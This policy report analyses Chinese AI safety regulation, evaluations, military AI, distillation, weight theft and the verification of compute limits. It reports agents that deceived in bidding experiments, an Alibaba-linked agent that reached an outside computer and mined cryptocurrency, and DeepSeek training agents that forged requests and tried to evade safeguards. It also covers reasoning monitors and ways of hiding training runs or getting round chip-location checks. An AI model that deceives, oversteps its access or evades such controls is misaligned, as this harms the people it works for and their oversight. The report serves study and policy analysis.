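CAISI is part of a government that wants the world to buy American AI, and Anthropic competes with Zhipu. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, presented CAISI's DeepSeek results as proof that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", and NIST counts repeating Chinese government narratives as one of the models' faults.

But CAISI has also published results that don't suit Lutnick's message, such as GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. It also found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). Other researchers can download the Chinese models and repeat the tests that use public questions, but they can't exactly repeat the hijacking or safeguard tests, because CAISI keeps those questions private.

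Others have since used the 12-fold figure more loosely. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), applies it in the present tense to "DeepSeek-based agents" in general, although CAISI had measured only one model, from May 2025. CAISI's published evaluation of V4 Pro in May 2026 covered only capability and cost. The later GLM-5.2 assessment suggests that DeepSeek's newer models are still easier to hijack than Zhipu's, but that doesn't mean they are 12 times worse than the latest American ones.

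Remler, who used to work on AI policy at the State Department, assesses seven Chinese developers, drawing on published evaluations, Chinese laws and policies, and discussions with dozens of experts from government, industry and civil society. He mostly warns that the Communist Party or criminals could use Chinese models for hacking, espionage, censorship and propaganda, so his report is more useful on deliberate misuse than on accidents. He also argues that China's rules for AI are meant for political control and are "not about safety in the Western sense".

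### What Chinese rules require

The binding rules support much of Remler's argument. Under measures introduced in 2023, generative AI must reflect "socialist core values" and refuse to produce content that subverts state power. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. Under a technical standard from 2024, companies are to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and make sure it refuses at least 95% of those they test.

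Such a test covers what a model writes and not what it does with software tools, so a model could pass and still deceive its developers. The 2023 measures also exempt AI that a company or research institute develops but doesn't offer to the public in China. They would not have covered an internal test like OpenAI's ExploitGym, and they don't cover the PLA's own systems.

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* reports that the Cyberspace Administration and two other government bodies issued joint guidance on AI agents on 8 May 2026. According to *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, the guidance calls for agents to stay within their authority and for systems to block abnormal behaviour. Agents in sensitive fields could face extra testing and product recalls. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI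 Governance* adds that the authorities have moved from writing rules to supervising companies.

A separate series of documents deals with loss of control more directly. In September 2025, TC260, an official standards committee, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that the framework showed growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. Remler notes that the framework also lists "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk. Both descriptions are accurate, because *anquan*, the Chinese word for safety, also covers political security.

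Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. In its preface, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may become unable to predict or control where this leads. According to Reuters, the listed risks include agents that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or exploit weaknesses in isolated computer systems. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, notes that the framework also treats foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off China's supplies.

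In an interview carried by 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law described the framework, which is not law, as guidance that regulators can use as a yardstick when they supervise companies. That may give it considerable force, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to keep their regulators happy, but it will depend on who checks whether companies follow it.

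Safety testing in China appears to be weak. In February 2025, China set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not seem designed to test frontier models independently. In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology centre, said that regular professional testing of safety guardrails still needed to be put in place, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). His remark is more convincing than the same claim from an American would be, because a Chinese official had little to gain by inventing the problem.

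### What the laboratories test and publish

The most detailed Chinese plan for dealing with catastrophic risk came from outside the regulator. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

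Shanghai AI Laboratory then tested recent Chinese and foreign models for seven dangers, including hacking, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It found that no model had crossed a red line, but some reasoning models had crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. It could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These tests were much closer to what alignment researchers mean by safety than the questions in the 2024 standard, but the laboratory can't make Alibaba or DeepSeek suspend anything.

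At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Concordia presented the results of monitoring 47 frontier models from around the world. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reports Concordia's warnings that frontier models can find software flaws on their own and that AI has begun to improve itself.

Companies publish less about their own models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Zhipu and 15 other companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. At the end of 2025, METR listed 12 companies with such plans, none of them Chinese. When Zhipu released GLM-5.2, it published coding scores but, according to CAISI, no results for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. DeepSeek has been more open at times. It published safety tests of R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, and a year later it disclosed that agents in its training system had tried to forge requests from users and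 get around safeguards. It tightened access controls in response. Reuters reports that Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi have begun setting up their own safety evaluation teams.

### Chinese agents that misbehave

Chinese systems show the same kinds of misbehaviour as American ones. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits placed on them. Most were controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures.

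In a March 2026 experiment, researchers from several Chinese universities and the security company 360 had AI agents bid for a contract after telling them what their product could do and what the customer needed. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions. The rates for DeepSeek and Moonshot models were 84% and 88%. After the agents had a chance to learn from earlier rounds, the rates rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models gave similar results. Two months later, the Chinese government's guidance on agents listed bidding among the jobs they could do.

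A less artificial case involved ROME, an agent linked to Alibaba. Its developers reported that it had connected to an outside computer without being told to and used some of their computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Security systems detected and stopped this. Reuters found no evidence that the agent had spread to the wider internet, or that any Chinese agent had escaped by itself or evaded a shutdown.

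Several things could explain why this record looks better than the American one. Chinese laboratories may contain their agents more carefully. Their models may also be too weak to break out. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested this when he said that Chinese developers might have to advance further before they encountered such cases. Or an escape may have gone unreported, a possibility that Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment raised with Reuters. Chinese companies face less public scrutiny than American ones, and fewer of their employees speak out.

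### What the armed forces write about their own AI

Lim counted 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025 on the commander's final authority. They came from more than 145,000 articles that the PLA's newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. He searched the full text of those articles for Chinese terms about AI, command and Party control, and worked with a subset of about 57,000. He counted an article if it explicitly gave a human commander the decision or the responsibility for it, using phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". He did not sort the articles by hand.

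The increase is smaller relative to the newspaper's coverage of AI, which grew from 967 articles in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. If all the articles on the commander's authority are among these, their share rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Keyword searches can also pick up articles that mention the principle in passing or describe a foreign army.

Lim's study is still useful evidence of an institutional commitment. The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, which has authorised the same message for eight years while becoming more enthusiastic about AI. An officer who proposed letting software decide when to fire would have to argue against a published position. But the articles can't show whether commanders can see the data behind a recommendation, or how often they reject one.

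Chinese defence experts have been franker in specialist journals. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese articles about military AI from 2020 to 2022 and studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. Members of the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. The writers complained about the PLA's sensors, its standards for testing and evaluation, and how it collects and manages data. Many feared that AI they could not trust might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on Chinese troops.

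Bresnick thinks it unlikely that the authors deliberately misrepresented the technology, because they were writing for Chinese specialists. Criticising the PLA can also harm a career, which makes admissions of weakness more believable. But the authors may not have known about classified projects, and Bresnick makes no claim about how much influence they had. The articles are also dated, since they predate the general-purpose models that the PLA has recently tried to buy. They show that Chinese experts knew in 2022 that the PLA's testing was weak, but not whether anyone has fixed it since.

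### Software in place of distrusted officers

The purges may have made the commander's final authority a weaker safeguard. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, whom Lim describes as the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Liu's post as head of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, was left empty for the first time since the Cultural Revolution.

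Lim argues that Xi's doubts about his officers' competence explain both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI, because Xi hopes machines will make up for what the officers lack. Probasco and colleagues reached a similar view of the PLA's motives from its requests for decision-support software.

Suppose that such software reports that an American destroyer near Taiwan is about to fire. An experienced officer may remember a similar radar pattern from an exercise that ended peacefully, and wait. His newly promoted replacement has no such memory and has seen what happens to officers who lose the leadership's trust. He can blame the software if he follows it and is wrong, but he has no excuse if he wrongly overrules it. The software's report therefore in effect determines his decision, even though a human has the final say, as the newspaper promises.

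The purges could also have the opposite effect and slow the PLA's adoption of AI, because an officer who fears investigation might refuse to approve a new system in case it fails. Lim's evidence consists of published articles and known removals, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

### Two inferences about a secretive state

People who know little about the inside of the Chinese programme tend to rely on one of two general arguments. One is that secrecy and hierarchy hide failures. Engineers don't report bad news to superiors who may punish them, and censors keep accidents out of the press, so other laboratories never learn from them. In the Soviet nuclear industry, for example, engineers at the Ignalina power station in Lithuania found in 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power of a Chernobyl-type reactor. The industry did not correct the flaw, and the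 operators at Chernobyl did not know how serious it was when they tried to shut their reactor down in 1986.

The other argument is that a party that prizes control above everything will not use a machine it can't control. In a 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". The government has also acted on such concerns. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, after regulators approved it.

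The Baidu case supports the argument about control only where the danger is political speech. The Soviet leadership also prized control, and that did not make its reactors safe. China's open-weight models are strong evidence against extending the argument to other dangers. Once a company has published a model's weights, Beijing can't recall them or stop users from removing the censorship, yet it has encouraged companies to publish because this spreads Chinese technology. The Party evidently accepts some loss of control when it expects a large enough benefit, and it might do the same for a military advantage over the United States.

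The argument about secrecy has better support, but it is mostly indirect. Chinese companies disclose less, there is little independent testing, and officers have reason to fear reporting bad news. These conditions make it easier to hide a failure, but they don't show that a serious AI failure has occurred. DeepSeek's disclosure and the ROME report show that Chinese developers sometimes admit problems they could have kept quiet.

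The test results justify a higher estimate of the risk that criminals or terrorists will misuse a published Chinese model, but not an estimate that accidental loss of control is 12 times, or even twice, as likely in a Chinese laboratory as in an American one, since the known escapes have been American. Neither Lim nor Bresnick reports a measured error rate for the PLA's systems, so anyone who assigns a number to the risk from them is relying mainly on a general view of how secretive armies behave.

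## Whether one country's safety work makes another's programme safer

An American laboratory can make a Chinese one safer by publishing a method that Chinese engineers choose to copy, even without an agreement between their governments. Even a small spillover lowers the total risk. Companies tend to copy whatever improves their products, but a military laboratory is harder to influence this way. It has to want the result and be able to learn the method from public sources, afford it, and use it without letting outsiders see its work.

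Software that monitors a model's reasoning, as OpenAI's does, would meet these conditions. OpenAI has published research on how such monitors work, so a PLA laboratory could build one and run it on a closed network with some extra compute. Commanders would probably want it, because an agent that ignores their orders is of little use to them. But a unit that attacks foreign computer networks doesn't want a model that refuses to help, so it has no use for research on refusals. The PLA is also unlikely to copy Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators, who would have to see its secret projects. American safety work can therefore do more to prevent accidents in a Chinese military programme than deliberate attacks.

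### Methods and tests that have crossed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a safety method that Chinese companies adopted quickly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic technique in 2017. To apply it to a chatbot, a developer has people compare pairs of answers, trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Alibaba and DeepSeek have both used forms of RLHF.

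In 2023 researchers at Peking University extended the technique in a method called Safe RLHF. A single score can reward a harmful answer for being helpful, so they trained two models to score helpfulness and harm separately. The chatbot then learns to be as helpful as possible while keeping the expected harm below a set limit. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle used the Peking University group's collections of labelled answers to test WildGuard, a filter for harmful content.

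RLHF makes a chatbot more useful as well as safer, which is probably why it spread so fast. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, gives it as an example of a safety technique that improves performance. A method that only made models safer would do less to strengthen a rival, but the rival would also have less reason to adopt it.

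Chinese developers use foreign tests as well. DeepSeek tested R1's safety with HarmBench, a largely American test, and a set of attack prompts that Anthropic had collected, and published the results in *Nature*. The PLA could run the same public tests on a chatbot without telling anyone, but a program that identifies ships needs quite different tests. Chinese defence experts have complained about the PLA's testing, which suggests that it could benefit from better methods from abroad, but not that it has adopted any.

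### Collaboration and imitation

American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers and has remained ahead since, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author. Many of the people who read such papers also work in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States.

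Military researchers benefit less from contact with foreign academics. Governments usually advise academics to check a foreign partner's military links, so a PLA engineer is unlikely to write a paper with someone at Berkeley. The engineer is more likely to hear of a new safety method from a civilian colleague at a Chinese university that also does military work.

Followers can also imitate what the leading companies do, though Chinese companies have copied the promises more readily than the detailed plans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published plans for handling severe risks in 2023 and 2024. A think tank under China's industry ministry then released voluntary safety commitments, which a first batch of 17 companies signed. Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework in 2025, but METR's list of companies with published plans still included no Chinese companies at the end of that year.

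The leader can also set a bad example. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, and a Chinese officer who wants to skip a test can now point to Hegseth's memo on imperfect alignment.

Followers can learn from the leader's accidents too, if the leader publishes them. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack may have prompted the warning about isolated computer systems in China's September framework, though the committee may already have been working on it.

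Civil aviation is a more encouraging precedent. Schmidt Sciences, which funds AI research, quotes the political scientist Jeffrey Ding as saying that China has a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. Boeing and American regulators helped train Chinese aviation staff after a series of crashes in the 1990s, so foreign methods probably contributed to the improvement. But an airline can't easily hide a crash, and it loses passengers if people think it unsafe. The PLA faces much less of this pressure.

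### Sharing without strengthening a rival

Governments worry that sharing safety research will help a rival in other ways. Bucknall and colleagues rate four areas of research against four such risks. Cooperation might push forward the most advanced AI anywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

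| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

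The ratings are the researchers' judgements. They consider verification and protocols the easier areas but don't advise against cooperation in the other two.

A common form for reporting AI incidents would pass all four criteria. It could record what an agent had been able to access, how staff noticed that it had exceeded its authority, and how long they took to stop it. The answers would not teach anyone to build a better model, and both countries already know that these facts matter. A laboratory could leave out the software flaw that the agent exploited. Neither side would need access to the other's computers. A PLA laboratory could use the form internally without sending any reports abroad.

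If two rival states jointly tested whether a model could shut down a power grid, the test would fail because a realistic version would need details of how a real grid is defended, which neither state would give the other. The testers would also have to look for techniques that improve the model's performance, to find out the most it could do. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. A rival could use a new discovery of that kind in its own models, or use the test scores to guide the development of a cyber weapon. The British and American institutes have tested models together, but they belong to allies. Rivals could more safely work together on tests for false or biased answers.

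The least risky areas may also bring the smallest benefits. Protocols are easy to share because they mostly record what both sides already know, so they can't solve a technical problem that neither has solved. They can still help engineers who know what they ought to do but need a standard to persuade their managers.

### The precedent of nuclear weapon locks

The United States has helped make a rival's weapons programme safer before. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that stops anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe. According to Bucknall and colleagues, who draw on Ding's research, the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. A Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders would have endangered Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough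 to explain without revealing how American weapons worked.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States may again want to help keep a competitor safer in order to protect itself. But the United States did not share everything about its nuclear weapon locks, known as permissive action links (PALs). Engineers built the later ones deeper into the weapons, so explaining them fully would have revealed much more about the weapons. The Clinton administration turned down a Chinese request for PAL technology in the 1990s for this reason. American and Chinese specialists did exchange other nuclear security techniques between 1994 and 1999.

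The New York Times reported in 2007 that the United States had spent about $100 million helping Pakistan secure its nuclear weapons. The money paid for items including helicopters, night-vision equipment and training. The United States did not supply permissive action links (PALs), the code locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, partly because of legal restrictions. Pakistani officials also feared that American devices would contain a hidden off switch. Chinese officials might have the same suspicion about American monitoring software. A published design would be easier to trust, because Chinese engineers could build the software themselves.

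The parallel with AI is imperfect. In the 1960s American engineers had a working lock for nuclear weapons, whereas nobody has a reliable way to control a superintelligence. Safety methods such as RLHF also make a model more useful, while a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Nuclear weapons stay in service for decades, but developers replace their models every few months, so a safety method may be out of date by the time two governments agree to share it. Like a lock, which does nothing to stop a leader who has the code from ordering an attack, a good AI monitor would not stop a government from misusing an obedient system.

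### Distillation

Capabilities can cross borders more easily than safeguards. Suppose a Chinese company wants its model to write better software. It could send an American model a million programming questions, keep the answers that work and train its own model to produce similar ones. Its model would get better at programming, but the company would have no reason to collect the American model's refusals to write malicious software. The American developer's filters and monitors would also remain on the developer's own servers.

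According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models*, OpenAI told Congress in a memo on 12 February 2026 that safeguards often disappear in distillation, which makes misuse in biology and chemistry easier. It also accused DeepSeek employees of reaching its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, Liu (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that authoritarian governments could use the resulting models for cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

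Distillation doesn't always remove safeguards, because a developer can copy the original model's refusals along with its skills, or add new ones. American agencies also accuse Zhipu of distillation, but its GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking questions in CAISI's tests.

The US government took up the companies' complaints in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that distillation could remove guardrails. He was referring to guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", which have little to do with biological weapons. The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar.

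On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu in a joint advisory. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how Chinese companies develop AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that some of the companies allegedly asked a model to describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, to extract steps its developer keeps hidden. The agencies thought the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them.

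Anthropic published its own figures that month. The daily averages below follow from the totals and periods that EconoTimes reports.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
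| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

The shorter periods may have been unusually busy. Anthropic's first count for Alibaba was also much lower, at 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Either the traffic rose steeply in the summer or Anthropic's first count missed most of it. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude.

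None of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The Commerce Ministry also rejected them. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain Chinese AI.

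A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai points out that Anthropic used its February announcement to argue for American chip controls. Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). Neither point shows that Anthropic's accusations are false, but outsiders can't check the private account records behind its figures.

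### Theft of model weights

A rival that stole a model's weights would gain much more than it could from distillation, because it would have the whole model and could run it without training anything. Any refusals trained into the model would come with it, but the rival could remove them with a little further training. The rival would also have a system as capable as the leader's without the experience that the leader's staff gained from training and testing it, so a military laboratory running the stolen model might not know what to watch for.

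Model weights are large files, but they are easy to move. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An internet connection of 100 megabits a second could carry them in about 15 hours. If a company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the servers that hold the weights, the theft would take more than two months and be more likely to be noticed. But thieves have other methods. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal model weights, including bribing staff and tampering with equipment.

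Federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The case concerned how to build and run AI hardware, not a finished model. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports testimony at a House hearing in June 2026 that the Chinese military would be the first to benefit from stolen technology. The witnesses disagreed about how to respond. John Yang, who heads a civil rights group for Asian Americans, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Treating every Chinese researcher as a possible spy could also end collaborations that spread safety methods.

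### Why security reaches a rival's programme most directly

Most safety research makes a Chinese programme safer only if somebody in China decides to use it. Better security at American companies limits what that programme can do whether or not anyone in China cooperates. It reduces the help that a foreign army gets with an attack and delays when a Chinese laboratory has a system capable of escaping. It also gives the leader more time for safety work. If security halved the rate at which the follower picked up the leader's discoveries, the leader in Gan's scenario could pause for about 17 months instead of 12.

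Much of this protection depends on the companies themselves. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls did not cover large-scale distillation. Anthropic reported in October that, in early results, its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. It said the safeguards could block legitimate requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The September advisory suggested that companies could also secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that an innocent customer would have no way of knowing.

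A Chinese company that can't reach Claude directly may still be able to buy records of other people's conversations with it, and Martindale describes such purchases as harder to stop. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee say that American firms are helping to supply data for training Chinese models. Better security also doesn't make Chinese developers more careful with the systems they build themselves. And American companies publish the weights of some of their models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the PLA can download them.

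## Whether limits could be verified against a secret programme

A government would have a good chance of noticing if a rival secretly trained a frontier model, because training one takes many scarce chips, a lot of electricity and large buildings. It would have little chance of noticing a small training run, or of learning what software an army runs on ordinary servers. As algorithms improve, small runs will be enough for tasks that need a frontier-scale run today.

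### What a secret training run needs

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 10¹⁵. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that one achieves 40% of its maximum. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds) it performs:

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ = about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations

Dividing the size of a training run by this figure gives the number of chips it needs. Each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server, network and cooling.

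| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest known runs of 2025 | about 146,000 | about 205 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's draft treaty would ban training | about 290 | about 0.4 MW |

The larger run uses as much electricity as about 170,000 American homes. The smaller one needs 37 servers with eight chips each, which would fit in a university basement and use about as much power as a large supermarket.

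A state could make the larger run less conspicuous by training for longer. Over a year instead of 100 days, the run would need about 40,000 chips and 56 MW. The state could also divide those chips among 20 sites, each using less than 3 MW. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips must constantly exchange data, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that it will soon work almost as well as training in one place. The paper makes this and other pessimistic assumptions so that its proposals would still work if hiding became easier.

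Better algorithms help a secret project even more. MIRI's drafters cite a yearly fall of two-thirds in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ in three years, requiring 5,400 chips and less than 8 MW. In under six years it would take 10²⁴. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore think that no agreement could keep AI below a particular level of ability indefinitely. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced systems while countries prepare defences against them.

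### Counting chips

Chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects and few factories can make the best ones. Under full chip accounting, each country would declare who owned its chips and where they were, from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample. Nobody could then collect 146,000 chips for a secret project without leaving a large number unaccounted for.

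The main difficulty is the chips that already exist. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, roughly a third of China's compute. Even the lowest figure is about twice what the larger run needs. The smuggled chips probably have many owners, most of them commercial, so they are not evidence of a secret project. But China could equip a secret project with chips that no American company could account for.

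Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these chips, and the rest of the estimate allows for undetected smuggling. Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, the company puts the diversion found in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent". That figure excludes smugglers who were not caught, and Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls.

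C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that smugglers get chips into China through university purchases, shipments via other Asian countries and companies with obscure owners. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the group traced $13.4 million of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. At about $30,000 a chip, that is fewer than 450 chips, so those trade records cover very little of the traffic that Epoch AI estimates. One alleged case is much larger. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October American authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million of servers under paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

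### Checking where a chip is

Regulators could find some diverted chips by timing each chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was in Malaysia. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler could delay that reply but couldn't bring it under 10 milliseconds, because no signal travels faster than light.

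Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location verification on H100s. *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, 2026), a study for Georgetown's CSET, assesses how far such checks could help to enforce export controls. According to CSET's summary, it concludes that the most effective system would probably combine timed messages with a small number of physical inspections. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would require location checks for advanced chips.

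A location check that relies on a chip's secret key fails if someone extracts the key and uses it on another machine. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical peculiarities instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip, in which case the regulator knows that it is missing but not where it has gone.

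Location checks do not show who is using a chip, so a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese laboratory rents would pass every one. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented computing supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute, and CNAS (2026) calls it "virtually impossible" to stop banned users from reaching chips through the cloud.

American location checks also don't cover the chips that China makes for itself. A treaty would need both countries to declare the output of their chip factories and admit inspectors to confirm it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses another safeguard, a built-in limit on how many chips can work together. That would make a stolen chip much less useful for training a large model, but it could only apply to chips designed with it.

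### Satellites, spies and inspectors

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* groups verification methods by how much cooperation they require from the suspected country. Satellites and intelligence require little or none, so they could be used against a state that had signed no agreement.

A satellite can photograph a large data centre's cooling equipment and power lines, and an infrared camera can detect its heat. A 205 MW site would be hard to disguise in open country. But a state could put its chips underground or inside a large aluminium smelter, which already uses several hundred megawatts. Baker and colleagues also mention underwater data centres, although few companies know how to build them and those companies' staff might reveal the project.

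False alarms are a serious problem when secret sites are rare. Suppose China has 500 large industrial buildings that might hold AI chips, and one of them does. If analysts studying satellite pictures have a 90% chance of recognising the real site and wrongly suspect 2% of the others, they will wrongly suspect about ten buildings. Any one suspect then has only about an 8% chance of being the secret site. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why satellite pictures are a very poor reason to bomb a building, even though they can justify inspecting it.

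Spies can discover things that cameras can't record. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers (Crouse, 2025, *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*). Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But a government may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its source, and intelligence can be badly wrong. In 2002 American agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but nobody found them after the invasion.

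Inspectors can settle such doubts if the host lets them in quickly. They can count chips, check the building against its plans for hidden rooms, and leave tamper-evident cameras. In the 24 hours the MIRI draft allows a suspected country, one lorry could remove the smaller run's 37 servers, which weigh about five tonnes. The larger run's 18,000 servers weigh well over 2,000 tonnes, and the power lines and cooling would still be there when inspectors arrived.

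### Checking what a known data centre is doing

A state need not hide a building if it can lie about what happens inside. Baker and colleagues break the problem into four claims that inspectors must confirm:

1. The country used its declared chips for the training and other work it reported.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. The country has no large undeclared collections of chips.

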